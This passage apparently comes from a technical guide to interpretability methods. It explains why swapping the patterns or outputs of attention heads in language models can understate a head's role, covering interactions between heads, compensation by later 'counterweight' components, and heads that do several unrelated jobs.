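Other heads in the middle layers carry part of that remainder. Sun and colleagues picked auxiliary heads by hand from those with large output-swap effects: four in Llama-3, one in Gemma-3, one in OLMo-2 and none in Qwen-3. The auxiliary heads alone generally reproduced or removed less of the effect than the decision heads did. Adding them to the decision heads usually helped, though by varying amounts. Because the auxiliary heads were picked by hand, we can't assume that the two groups together are complete.

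The share that a set of heads explains can also depend on the direction of the swap. In each model, Sun and colleagues selected eight earlier heads that attend to the persuasive passage and swapped their outputs together. In Gemma-3, copying these outputs from the persuasive run into the anonymised one produced 12% of the difference in the correct option's probability, while copying them the other way removed 63% of it. In Llama-3, the first swap produced 72% of the difference and the second removed 46%. Llama-3 therefore appears to depend more on these heads than Gemma-3 does in the first direction, but less in the second.

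### When a swap has little effect

A weak result can mean that the head doesn't matter for the task. It can also mean that the swap hardly changed anything, that the measure missed the change, or that other parts of the model made up for it.

#### The head's output hardly changed

Some heads produce nearly the same pattern on every input. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* reports an experiment on Qwen3-4B in which the 10% of heads whose attention varied least were given fixed patterns, averaged over many inputs. Without further training, average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 0.37 percentage points. Swapping a donor's pattern into one of these heads would probably also have little effect. The model may still depend on the head, because the head's values still vary with the input.

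The attention pattern can also change a lot while the head's output stays almost the same, if the positions that gain and lose weight have similar value vectors.

Before looking at the model's answer, a researcher can check for both problems by calculating how much the swap changes the head's output. If the change is tiny compared with how much the output usually varies between inputs, the swap was too weak to test the head. A donor with a more different attention pattern might help. If the head's values carry the information, swapping the head's output might help instead.

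#### The answer stayed the same but the scores moved

Sun and colleagues tested the same heads on BBQ, a set of questions about people. Each question has a short context that leaves the answer open and a longer one that settles it. They copied each head's output from the run with the longer context into the run with the short one, using 500 pairs per model. Copying L17H24's output made Llama give the answer supported by the longer context in 44.6% of pairs, while copying L24H29's output made Qwen do so in only 6.0%.

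Qwen's head nevertheless had the larger effect on the scores. Before the swap, the justified answer was 22.80 logits behind "cannot be determined" on average, and the swap reduced the gap to 11.51. In Llama-3, the swap reduced the gap by only 4.64 logits, but that was often enough to change the answer. Counting only changed answers would therefore make Qwen's head appear to have almost no effect.

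#### Two heads together do more than the sum

The joint effect of several heads often differs from the sum of their separate effects. On the factual questions, swapping the outputs of Qwen's two decision heads raised the correct option's probability by 28.00 and 36.01 points separately, but by 79.69 points together. On the web pages, the separate effects were 13.85 and 10.27 points, and the joint effect was 47.63 points.

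Part of this may come from the probability scale. Suppose the wrong option leads by 10 logits, and swapping the pattern of either of two heads closes the gap by 6. After one swap, the right option is still 4 logits behind, which gives it a probability of about 2% if there are only two options. After both swaps, it leads by 2 and has a probability of about 88%. Each swap adds 6 logits whether or not the other is made, but measured by probability, either swap alone appears to have almost no effect.

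This can't explain the results of a 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. One prompt named four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then began to list them again, leaving out mango, so the model should answer "Mango". In the second prompt, the repeated list included mango and left out orange. Copying the output of head 4 in layer 12 from the first run to the second recovered 17.2% of the gap in logit difference between the runs, and copying the output of head 9 recovered the same share. Copying both recovered 74.8%, close to the 79.9% recovered by copying all sixteen heads in the layer.

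Heads 4 and 9 are in the same layer and work in parallel, so neither can use the other's output. The extra effect must arise in later layers. For example, an MLP might respond strongly only when it receives both heads' contributions. The experiment used a single pair of prompts, so the figures could be quite different for other lists.

These were output swaps, and a pattern swap might have missed head 9's effect. From the answer position, this head put 56% of its attention on the word "Man" at the start of the prompt and about 39% on the digit 1, which appears before each listed fruit. Both prompts have "Man" and the 1s in the same places. If the head attends to them in both runs, its attention patterns are nearly the same, so its contribution to the difference must come from its values.

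A search that tests heads one at a time can miss a pair like this. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a model with 1,152 heads has about 663,000 pairs. A researcher can instead swap all the heads in a layer, then restore one head's original output or pattern at a time. If the effect depends on swapping both heads in a pair, restoring either one should remove much of it.

#### Other heads already do the same job

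When two heads do the same job, putting heads back one at a time doesn't reveal the overlap, because the remaining head is still enough to produce the effect. The researcher has to swap both heads and compare the result with swapping each one alone.

In the fruit experiment, whether layer 12 seemed dispensable depended on the prompt. Removing the output of all sixteen heads left 92.6% of the model's preference for "Mango" on the first prompt, but it almost completely erased the preference for "Orange" on the second. A test on the first prompt alone would have suggested that the other layers are always sufficient without these heads.

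Tests on single heads can understate the effect of changing a group of heads. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* fixed the attention patterns of heads in a 124-million-parameter model and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Fixing one of the least variable heads raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. Fixing 36 such heads at once raised it by 5.1% before further training, more than twice the total of 36 increases of 0.058%. The other heads may have compensated for a single fixed head but not for many, or the small errors may have compounded.

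### Compensation by later components

When researchers remove or alter a component, later components often change and partly restore the original answer, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the heads that copy the right name in the sentences about John and Mary makes some backup heads contribute more, and the heads that normally lower the model's preference for that name lower it less.

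*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that when a model seems to repair damage to one component, the apparent repair usually comes from later components that were already opposing that component's effect. The researchers gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict on each statement. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations step by step from their normal values towards their values on the partner statement, then measured what later components contributed.

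If λ is the strength of the signal in those neurons, the contribution of a later component was roughly

contribution = baseline + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons don't distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the partner's value. If the slope γ is negative, the component works against the signal in the normal run. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, so the component appears to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. When they weakened and then reversed the signal in Qwen2.5, one counterweight's contribution rose from −5.7 to +8.7.

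Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well. A component that switched on only after damage would instead show a flat line and then a rise. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the John and Mary sentences followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

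In a pattern swap, a counterweight makes the total effect smaller than the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes +3 to the score for "red" minus the score for "green", and a later counterweight contributes −1, for a total of +2. If the swap reverses the head's contribution to −3, the counterweight's contribution becomes +1 and the total becomes −2. The head's direct contribution changes by 6, but the total changes by only 4. This doesn't require any part of the model to detect the swap, because the counterweight cancels a third of the head's contribution both before and after it.

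A researcher can try to distinguish a counterweight from a backup by mixing the two patterns, for example 75% recipient and 25% donor, then half and half. Each row of the mixture still sums to one, and the altered head's output changes in proportion to the donor's share. If a later component's output also changes in proportion, the component is probably a counterweight. If its output stays the same until the donor's share is large and then changes suddenly, it behaves more like a backup.

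The evidence for counterweights is still narrow. Most of it comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so 52 of 68 may not be typical. They also acknowledge that some components may be idle until another part of the model fails. Their method for predicting the size of γ from the model's weights covers only signals that a component reads directly. It misses compensation that works by changing a later head's attention pattern. A pattern swap could well cause this kind of compensation, because later heads compute new patterns from the altered state.

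### One head on other kinds of text

A head that explains much of the effect on one task may have a broader function or several unrelated ones. The BBQ results suggest this is true of the persuasion heads. Of Llama-3's 1,024 heads, L17H24 had the largest effect both when persuasion misled the model and when new evidence justified a different answer. It seems to help select an option whatever the reason for the choice, so "persuasion head" would be a misleading name.

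In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for studying a head's behaviour across a wide range of text. They used it on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, as that task requires. It also attends between the parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and when a year such as 1776 is split into two tokens, it attends from "776" to "1". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour, which suggests that one head does three unrelated jobs.

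A pattern swap on line breaks would measure only one of the head's jobs. The result could also be misleading if the donor contained many years or long words, because the head's pattern would then reflect a different job from the one being tested.

Another head in the same model helps it answer multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the passages on which this head was most active. The examples they analysed included a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Their best guess is that this is a single general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

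Even a nearly perfect result on controlled prompts may capture only part of a head's role. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, a third head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other. The rule was much harder to see on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had no odd one out, and others didn't involve places at all. A pattern swap between two such lists could show that the head helps to find the foreign city, but we would need other kinds of text to learn what else it does.
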